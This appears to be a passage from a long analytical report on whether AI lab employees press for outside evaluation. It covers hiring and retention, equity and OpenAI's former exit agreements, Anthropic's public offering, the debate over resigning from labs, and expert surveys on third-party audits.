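Fast growth inflates these ratios, because a lab that is hiring heavily will have many arrivals for each departure even if people leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic's departures came to about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI's to about 21%. Growth explains part of Anthropic's lead but probably not all of it. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention is hard to judge at companies as small and young as Anthropic and OpenAI were.

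None of this shows that people went to Anthropic for its safety practices. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to acquire shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Safety was not among the reasons they gave. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which has a much weaker reputation for safety. If safety had been the main attraction, Meta should have drawn a smaller share.

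The DeepMind figures fit Stern's findings better. DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, notes that its hiring position worsened over the same period. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". These researchers seem to have wanted a workplace that gave them scientific freedom, which is different from one that accepts outside scrutiny.

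### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally approached leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, Amodei refused to match such offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers Meta had not approached, and added that Anthropic's employees were staying anyway.

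Several people accepted. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT, left OpenAI and became the new unit's chief scientist. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also joined. Joel Pobar left Anthropic to return to Meta, where he had spent many years. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a package worth up to $1.5 billion, though Meta said this description of its offer was inaccurate. He joined Meta that October.

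The refusals are hard to interpret. An Anthropic employee who turned Meta down may have trusted Anthropic more on safety, but leaving would also have meant giving up fast-rising shares and colleagues building some of the best models in the world. Meta's recruits had mostly worked on making models more capable, so their choices are weak evidence of what an alignment researcher would have done.

### Alignment researchers may choose differently

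Alignment researchers have more reason than most engineers to care about a lab's safety record, because it affects whether anyone will use their work. They also have a wider choice of employers that share their aims. Besides the labs, they can work for government institutes, universities and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

Pay differs greatly among these employers. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That year the UK AI Security Institute offered its researchers up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. The jobs differ in seniority, so this is only a rough comparison. A nonprofit can pay a good salary but can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing lab can be worth far more than the salary. A safety researcher who chooses government or a nonprofit over a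 frontier lab plainly gives up a lot of pay.

Some people do give it up. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR in late August 2026, before he publicly supported Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that he wants to show "that independent checks are possible". He does not complain about how Anthropic in particular treats evaluators. He thinks Anthropic's incidents have been less severe than OpenAI's partly because of luck.

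Others have gone in the opposite direction. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a foundation that funds work on AI risk, after almost seven years there, to help design the character of Anthropic's models. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had also worked elsewhere in the field. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say Korbak had been at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research.

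Their careers suggest that a lab's safety reputation doesn't alone decide where researchers work. By the time Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, the company had lost two safety teams and several prominent researchers, some of whom had publicly criticised it. People still went there to do safety work. Higher pay may have attracted them, but so may the chance to study the most advanced models and influence how a large company builds them. A researcher may even join a lab because she thinks it is careless and that she could make more of a difference there.

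A good safety reputation doesn't guarantee that worried people will stay. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before deciding to leave the industry. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* describes researchers leaving both companies in the same short period in early 2026, including Zoë Hitzig, who explained her resignation from OpenAI in The New York Times.

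A study like Stern's could answer the question. Researchers would ask people hired for alignment work about every offer they received, including salary, shares, access to computing power, freedom to publish and the lab's arrangements for outside evaluation. The most informative candidates would be those with offers from two labs whose arrangements for outside evaluation differed. Labs already know some of this about their own candidates, so Amodei could strengthen his claim considerably by publishing anonymous counts of the reasons recruits gave for joining.

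### What a good safety name might be worth

Suppose Calder, the invented AI lab, has such a good safety reputation that 200 recruits each accept $100,000 a year less than they would demand from a careless rival. That reputation then saves Calder $20 million a year in pay.

Calder invites outside evaluators to work in its offices. The evaluators take no payment, but Calder assigns ten of its own staff to help them, at a cost of $1 million each, and spends another $2 million on equipment and secure space. The total is $12 million, which is less than the reputation is worth to Calder.

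Then the evaluators find a problem, and Calder has to decide whether to delay its next model by three weeks. The company's revenue is $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, and it expects the new model to increase that by 5%. Each day of delay therefore costs it nearly $7 million. Three days of delay cancel out the whole year's saving on pay, and three weeks cost about $144 million. With these numbers, Calder's managers have a financial reason to let evaluators in, but a much larger one to ignore their recommendations.

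Even the first of those reasons is weaker than it looks. Calder would keep much of its reputation without the evaluators, because recruits also like its published research and its cautious chief executive. If only 50 of the 200 would demand full pay after Calder dropped the evaluators, the evaluators save it $5 million a year, which is less than they cost. Calder needs to know how many recruits care about this practice in particular, and that number can't be estimated from Amodei's unnamed "practice X".

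On the other hand, savings on pay may be the smallest part of what a lab gains by admitting evaluators. Meta's offers imply that a few researchers are worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab. If admitting evaluators persuaded even one of them to choose Calder over a rival, that could be worth more than the $20 million, and perhaps enough to justify a delay. But the researchers who attract such offers mostly work on making models more capable, while those who care most about outside scrutiny often work on safety. A lab would take recruits' views on evaluators most seriously if its best model builders shared them. Some do, including Coxon, who worked on pretraining.

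### Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that American labs must keep going to stay ahead of China, and says no company or country is prepared to build AI safely.

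Bengio does not condemn people who stay. He grants that they have far more information and resources than the public, and admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. But he was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that it and similar groups lack time "and people like you". He therefore stands to gain if researchers leave the labs, but the funding also answers a practical objection to leaving, because a researcher is more likely to quit if someone will pay her to do similar work elsewhere.

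The blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known argument against leaving, *Against SURA*, at the end of October (Alexander, 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried companies should stop work and worried employees should quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If governments fail to agree on one, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be well ahead of the others, so that they can use their lead for alignment research just before they build superintelligent AI. That plan needs strong alignment teams at the leading labs, and a wave of resignations would weaken them.

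Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks leaving a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's departure drew enormous attention, but Sharma's departure from the same company seven months earlier drew much less, so "obviously" is too strong.

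Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticizes the reasoning behind staying. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) says that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist case for winning the race, because each side believes it is the good one and must therefore go faster. The argument continued into early December. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he supports trying for a mutual pause first, and accepts some risk that the safety-minded companies will fail to arrange one among themselves.

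The reply most relevant to outside scrutiny is Halberstadt's short post *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026). He argues that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants, so if a researcher worried about extinction refuses an alignment job, someone equally good who doesn't share that worry will take it. He also thinks that resigning over a specific issue, especially together with colleagues, has far more influence than never having joined.

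Halberstadt and Amodei can't both be entirely right. If a lab can easily replace any candidate who turns it down, it has little reason to care why she did so, and Amodei's Race to the Top would make little progress. But Amodei says rivals change their practices after losing a few candidates, which would mean that refusing a job has some effect. Who is right probably depends on the candidate. A lab may have hundreds of good applicants for a junior alignment post but almost nobody who could replace a leading expert on deceptive models.

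Halberstadt recommends that new recruits state publicly, before they start, what would make them leave. A researcher who wants outside scrutiny could announce that she will resign if her lab ends its evaluators' access or blocks their report. The lab would know in advance that either step would mean losing her, and she would find it harder to talk herself out of leaving. The threat would be much stronger if twenty colleagues made it with her.

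### Who is left to complain?

Both sides of the argument about leaving face a selection problem. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 technical staff are worried enough to sign a letter demanding outside evaluation. Over a year, 40 of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried. The next letter gets at most 60 signatures. Managers could conclude from the smaller number that staff have become happier with the company's safety, even though nobody has changed their mind.

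The remaining 60 may also be less inclined to sign. They have lost their most outspoken allies, and some will have stayed because they think protest is pointless. Bengio quotes Coxon describing colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own work as safe as possible. Dismissals can have the same effect as resignations, and Korbak and colleagues say that their own dismissals made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. So worried staff who stay at a lab may put less pressure on it than they once did.

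Sorting between labs adds to the problem. If safety-minded researchers prefer Anthropic, they will gather there and become scarcer at its competitors. That fits the July petition, which a much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's managers hear the most demands for scrutiny from their own staff, although the company already accepts more of it than most. A rival that has lost its worried researchers faces fewer such demands, so the pressure to change would have to come from the candidates it fails to hire. Amodei's mechanism might therefore have the least effect on the labs that most need it, because a company that has stopped trying to recruit safety-minded people won't notice that they are turning it down.

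People who leave a lab can still press it from outside, and some take useful knowledge with them. Benton knows how Anthropic's safety team works, so he may ask better questions at METR than someone who has never worked at a lab. He would need a cooling-off period before assessing his former colleagues, but he could examine other companies. Anthropic lost an internal critic when he left, and whether he can do more good as an outside evaluator depends on how much the labs still let METR see.

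## Does owning shares make employees less willing to press for scrutiny?

Owning shares in a lab probably makes some employees less willing to press it for outside scrutiny, especially when the lab can take the shares away or the employees haven't earned them yet. OpenAI once threatened in its exit papers to take away shares that departing staff had already earned. It dropped that threat in May 2024, but employees who leave a lab still normally give up the shares they haven't yet earned. Once employees can sell their shares freely, the money may make it easier for them to resign and speak out.

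### How labs pay people in shares

A lab typically promises a new employee shares that vest, or become hers, in portions as she works there over several years. If she leaves, she normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. Companies often add new grants later, so even someone who has stayed for years may have unvested shares to lose.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they don't trade on an exchange and the company usually restricts who can buy them. Some labs therefore organise sales in which chosen investors buy shares from staff. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in such a sale. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees also sold shares to investors before the company went public. A company that decides who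 may join these sales can pressure former employees whose savings are in its shares.

A public offering loosens that hold, but usually not at once, because staff and early investors normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell their shares. The law firm Cooley's *Shares Eligible For Future Sale* explains that heavy selling by these shareholders could push down the share price.

### OpenAI's exit papers

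In spring 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement that was part of OpenAI's standard exit papers. He later wrote on LessWrong that the shares he expected to lose by refusing were probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May, the same day that Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI. Willison (2024) quotes her report that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for life and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

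Departing OpenAI staff had only 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep any vested "Units", as the company called its shares, according to a separation letter quoted in an extract posted by mhlakhani (2024). They got nothing for their silence except shares they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

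The secrecy clause probably helped the practice last. Recruits couldn't learn about the exit terms from former staff who had signed them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee was content or afraid. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers, so he was free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

The day after Piper's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement, in which he also said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, that would have been little comfort to someone deciding whether to sign, because she couldn't have known that it wouldn't.

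Four days later, Vox published leaked documents that made Altman's claim harder to believe. In April 2023 he had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity. The papers gave that company sweeping power to take equity from former employees or stop them from selling it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that Altman did know. His signature alone doesn't prove that, because chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read closely. But OpenAI's leaders as a group can hardly claim ignorance, because Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day condition in plain language.

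OpenAI sent former employees a memo on 23 May releasing them from the agreements. In July Kwon told senators that the company had voided the non-disparagement clauses for all current and former staff. By then, whistleblowers from OpenAI had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Senator Warren's office, they alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI had reformed, because otherwise companies might keep telling staff to honour a "code of silence".

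Pressure from former employees and the press almost certainly caused OpenAI to release its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. The company acted within a week of Piper's article, and the change closely matched the complaint. The case for crediting former staff is stronger for this change than for any other reform OpenAI made in 2024. But the change made people freer to speak without giving outsiders any new access to OpenAI's models or records.

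### What one employee could lose

Suppose a researcher at Calder, the invented lab, has $4 million of vested shares and $2 million still to vest. She wants Calder to delay a launch by three weeks so that outside evaluators can finish their work. Calder is worth $1 trillion, and the delay would cost it $144 million, as in the earlier example. The table shows what she could lose, before taxes, assuming that she would lose her job for criticizing Calder publicly and that the criticism would cut the share price by 5% if Calder were listed.

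| What she does | OpenAI's terms before May 2024 | Terms since then | After a public listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises Calder while working there, and loses her job | $6 million, or $2 million if she then signs and keeps quiet | $2 million | $2.2 million |
| Resigns quietly | $2 million if she signs, $6 million if she refuses | $2 million | $2 million |
| Resigns and criticises Calder | $6 million | $2 million | $2.2 million |
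| Persuades Calder to delay the launch | About $860 | About $860 | About $860, or $300,000 if the share price falls by 5% |

Under the old terms, criticising Calder after resigning would have cost her $4 million more than leaving quietly. Under the new terms, it costs her nothing extra while Calder is private, though bad publicity might lower the price at the next organised sale. But leaving still costs her $2 million, and so does losing her job for speaking out. Dropping the old threat therefore did much more for employees who had already decided to leave than for those who wanted to stay and argue.

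The delay lowers Calder's value by only about 0.014%, and the value of her shares falls in proportion. She has little financial reason to oppose outside evaluators unless investors see the delay as a sign of deeper trouble, or the evaluators might find something that frightens investors. She may therefore worry more about what evaluators publish than about how long they take.

### Coxon's two sets of shares

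When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he told Mills that he had worked there for four months (some other reports suggest less) and that staff had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had stayed two more months, some of his shares would have vested shortly before the company went public. The value of those shares is not publicly known.

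Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Because he criticized both companies, the objection that his attack on Anthropic helped its main rival is weak. Under OpenAI's old exit papers, he could have lost those shares for making the accusation, but the company had dropped that threat by the time he spoke. He might have spoken anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but he would have risked much more.

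Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably earned their stock by then. If so, some may have waited for the money before speaking out, while others may have felt able to leave only because they had it. The timing of a resignation may depend partly on when shares vest, so a lack of protest resignations is weak evidence that staff are satisfied.

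### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion at the offer price, the average for everyone else would be about $17 million. Early employees probably own far more than that, and recent recruits far less.

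*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year for some of theirs. However, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. The company scheduled further releases of shares for sale in December, January and February, with a much larger one after its annual results.

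Employees may find it hardest to welcome an embarrassing finding in the months after an offering, when they can see the value of their shares every day but can't sell them. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, so a holding worth $4 million at the first close would have lost about $390,000. METR's team was already working inside the company, and if METR published something alarming before the spring, most staff would be unable to sell in response.

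The founders have much more to lose than their staff, and more say over what evaluators may see. Their stakes average about $20 billion each at the offer price, so a 5% fall would cost them an average of about $1 billion each on paper. That loss may hardly affect their daily lives, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), though the pledges are not legally binding, according to the company's prospectus.

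About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares. Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add about $53 billion.

Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the temptation to protect their price, and may make it easier to justify. If a long-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million and the company adds shares worth $3 million, a 10% fall in the price costs her chosen charities $400,000. She might keep quiet about a problem to protect funding for malaria research. Some of the money could also go to nonprofits that examine AI labs. That would help pay for scrutiny, but an evaluator expecting a large gift of Anthropic shares would have a stake in Anthropic's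 success.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a promise to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, while the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing the industry would have to apply to every lab. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has somewhat more reason to be careful about a promise there than about one in an essay. But nothing suggests that the filing obliges Anthropic to keep its evaluators permanently or to show them more than it does now.

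In the filing, Anthropic also warned shareholders that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. It disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors who have read this have less reason to panic when evaluators ask for a delay. Still, Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

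Employees' shares may also give them some power over the company. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. If the trustees insisted on more scrutiny and the share price fell, employees could be voting on whether to overrule them with their own wealth at stake.

### Evidence that shares keep people quiet

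The best evidence from other industries concerns accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) studied American companies accused of misreporting their finances. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the misreporting, and those among them that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

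A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so it may become worthless if bad news pushes the share price below that level. The three economists think managers may have used options to discourage staff from reporting. The study can't fully rule out other explanations, since a company that grants many options may also attract more loyal staff. AI researchers often disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas false accounts are usually easier to recognise as wrong once someone finds them. An employee who owns shares in a lab can therefore probably persuade herself even more easily that nothing needs reporting.

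Money can also encourage people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, where the law often lets whistleblowers share the money that the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. This comparison isn't a clean experiment either, but the gap is large. The SEC similarly pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects. Its rewards would rarely help someone worried about a dangerous model, though, because releasing one may not break any financial law.

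After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Investors had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The letter shows that staff can use their bargaining power against the people who are supposed to oversee the company, and in this case they also had a financial reason to do so. It doesn't show that they acted for money, since many surely admired Altman or felt the board had explained itself badly.

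### How shares can help people to speak

An employee who has sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to lose her job. She can also work for a nonprofit or a government institute at much lower pay, or hire a lawyer if her old employer sues. A colleague with a mortgage and no savings may care just as much about safety but be unable to risk losing his job. By this reasoning, Anthropic's offering could eventually free hundreds of people who know the company well from depending on it for income.

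Shareholders may also want scrutiny because it protects the value of their shares. Suppose evaluators cost Calder 0.1% of its value but make a disaster that would halve that value one percentage point less likely. The researcher with $6 million of shares loses $6,000 from the cost and gains an expected $30,000 from the lower risk. She should welcome the evaluators if she plans to hold her shares for years, but if she plans to sell in the spring, she bears the cost and would have avoided most of the risk anyway.

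*Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (2010), by Richard Freeman, Douglas Kruse and Joseph Blasi, used a survey that asked more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies what they would do if they saw a colleague not working as well as he should. Those with a stake in the company's results were more likely to say they would step in. Dealing with a lazy colleague protects the share price, but a safety problem may lower it most when somebody makes the problem public. Owning shares could therefore encourage an employee to raise a danger with her manager but discourage her from telling the press. Even a sensible long-term shareholder may want less scrutiny than the public needs, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth in a disaster, while other people could suffer far greater harm.

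Owning shares hasn't stopped everyone at the labs from speaking out. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon while Anthropic was preparing its offering. Most of the lab employees who signed the July petition presumably owned shares too, since labs routinely pay in them, though nobody has published their holdings. The petition is weaker evidence than Hubinger's statement, however, because the companies supported it.

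The end of Anthropic's lock-up in 2027 will help test whether shares have been keeping worried employees quiet. If they have, public criticism should increase once employees can sell. The number of departures alone won't show this, because newly rich people also leave to retire or start companies. Better evidence will be how many of those who leave criticise Anthropic or go to work for its evaluators, and whether those who stay ask for more scrutiny than before.

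## Do researchers and lab staff support third-party audits?

Specialists in AI safety and governance almost unanimously say that labs should commission third-party audits. Far less is known about lab employees in general, because nobody appears to have published a representative survey of their views on the question. Hundreds of them publicly signed the July 2026 petition about AI risk, but it did not include a call for audits.

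### The 2023 benchmark

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take a survey that spring for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 51 (55%) replied. They chose the experts by hand, mostly for their work on AI safety and governance. About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, and most of the rest worked at universities, nonprofits and think tanks.

The experts rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The scale ran from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" scored 1.8 on average, and 98% of respondents agreed with it. Hiring outside red teams also scored 1.8.

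Third-party audits of a lab's governance scored lower, at 1.3, which still indicates clear support. Schuett and colleagues suggest this is because fewer people were familiar with the idea. The lower score matters because the full audits Brundage and colleagues later proposed would examine the whole company as well as its models.

Respondents were much less supportive of letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release. The table shows how three groups answered that question and two others about outsiders.

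| What labs should do | Everyone | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let other labs' researchers examine powerful models before release | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify an appropriate government body before releasing powerful models | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff seem keener than academics on scrutiny by fellow researchers and less keen on telling the government, but these differences were not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The question about rival labs was optional, and the published percentages imply that only 39 people answered it, seven of whom chose "I don't know".

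Across all 50 statements, lab staff agreed more than academics did, with an average rating of 1.54 compared with 1.16. The difference was statistically significant, but the test compared individual ratings, and each person gave dozens of them. The test therefore overstates the certainty of a result based on only 25 lab employees and 13 academics.

Even if all 41 experts who didn't reply opposed model audits, 50 of the 92 people invited, or 54%, would still have been in favour, so the missing replies don't seriously weaken the main finding. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem, because people who study AI risk for a living are more likely than other engineers to want audits. Of the 33 respondents who allowed their names to be published, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. The lab answers may therefore mostly reflect the views of Google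 DeepMind's safety and governance researchers.

### What later surveys add

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would do so, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. Uuk and colleagues assumed that each measure would be legally required, carried out well and overseen by competent regulators. The experts were therefore endorsing a well-run audit, which may be quite different from one that a lab arranges for itself. Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry.

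No survey of machine-learning researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked directly about audits of frontier labs. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the public about AI systems that might have conscious experiences. On average, 253 researchers were nearly neutral on whether governments should pass regulation now (-0.09), while 372 members of the public tended to agree (0.81). Yet the researchers supported developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79) and firmly rejected the idea that governments should never regulate (-1.17).

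If researchers feel the same way about audits, many would like labs to admit auditors but would hesitate to support a law requiring it. They may well feel differently, because conscious AI is a much more speculative concern than a model that can help with hacking. The survey also came before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed some minds.

There is even less evidence about lab employees. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey in which AI employees feared retaliation or didn't know where to report a concern. The paper quotes several answers but gives no sample size, response rate or percentages. One employee thought that anonymously telling journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed". The quoted answer doesn't mention outside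 auditors, though this employee might well welcome one.

AIWI has also invited employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take an anonymous survey on how they see risks and raise concerns, and promises a report. Because employees choose whether to take part, even a large number of replies would not make the results representative. AIWI says it won't compare companies, so the report may not show which companies' staff are most worried.

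### How many of OpenAI's staff signed the petition?

A petition shows how many people signed it but not how many saw it and declined. The usual substitute is the company's headcount. For the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development, the best figures for OpenAI are 394 signatures, according to Korbak and colleagues, and "roughly 4,500 employees", according to an organisation chart that The Information updated twelve days before the petition appeared. By these figures, 8.8% of employees signed.

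Both numbers are uncertain. Some of the 394 may have signed after July, since Korbak and colleagues were writing in October. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from its first day includes 330 people from OpenAI. The headcount of about 4,500 may be too low, because Fortune (2026) gave the same figure in March and reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If the company had hired at a steady rate, it would have had about 6,000 employees by late July.

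| OpenAI signatures | With 4,500 employees | With 6,000 employees | With 8,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 (first day) | 7.3% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 394 (later total) | 8.8% | 6.6% | 4.9% |

The share of OpenAI's staff who signed was therefore probably between 5% and 9%. The 3.3% that Mowshowitz quotes is almost certainly too low, since it implies that OpenAI had more than 10,000 employees. That headcount comes from LinkedIn, which can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles. The same rough figures probably also greatly exaggerate the gap between the two labs, showing Anthropic's staff as three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. A smaller gap weakens the case that Anthropic promised embedded evaluators first because its staff were more worried.

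The share of researchers who signed may also be a better measure than the share of all staff. Managers would care more about it, since researchers are harder to replace than sales staff. For example, if OpenAI had 1,500 researchers and 300 of them signed, the share would be 20%, more than twice the figure for the whole company. The real numbers are not public, and many signatories gave no job title.

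The other 91% or more of OpenAI's staff did not necessarily disagree, since some may have been on holiday, missed the petition or disliked its wording. A signature count therefore gives only a minimum for a statement's support.

The signatories did not all want the same thing. Amodei and Coxon both signed, and Coxon resigned in protest six weeks later. On the first day, only 70 of the 1,134 signatories left a public comment. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

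Brandon Houghton of OpenAI made one of the comments closest to a call for outside scrutiny. He worried that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems "beyond independent scrutiny", and wanted oversight that people could verify. His comment is not evidence that the other signatories support audits.

### Agreeing costs very little

Respondents could tick "strongly agree" without giving anything up. Schuett and colleagues did not specify how long an audit would take, who would choose the auditor or whether the auditor could delay a release, so someone who thought two weeks of test questions were enough could give the same answer as someone who wanted inspectors on site all year. They acknowledge that their abstract wording probably raised agreement.

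Their own results offer weak evidence of this. Lab staff gave an average of 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. A pause would cost the labs far more than commissioning an audit, and their employees would bear some of that cost.

Petitions are clearer evidence that support falls when it becomes risky. In 2024, 15 OpenAI employees, less than 2% of its staff, backed SB 1047 against the company's wishes. A share several times larger signed the 2026 petition, which OpenAI endorsed. The company's approval probably explains only part of the difference, because staff may have become more worried in the meantime, and some may have disliked the bill itself.

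Self-selection can distort a survey. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees want outside audits and the other 700 don't. If half of the supporters respond but only a fifth of the others do, there will be 150 replies in favour and 140 against. The survey would show 52% support, although the true figure is 30%.

Managers deciding whether to admit evaluators need to know what staff would do if the lab refused. Even sincere support for audits puts almost no pressure on a lab if employees would not raise the subject with a manager, turn down a job over it or resign.

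### Some supporters keep quiet

On the first day of the July petition, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, even though some of their leaders had signed openly. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their managers. Still, if so many people hide their names when their employers approve, many who agree with a petition their employers oppose probably won't sign it at all.

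Other employees speak only through reporters. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously told journalists about AI safety concerns. It also followed six whistleblowers who eventually gave their names. One still works for the company concerned. Another won a legal case but cannot find work, which gives other lab employees a good reason not to sign anything.

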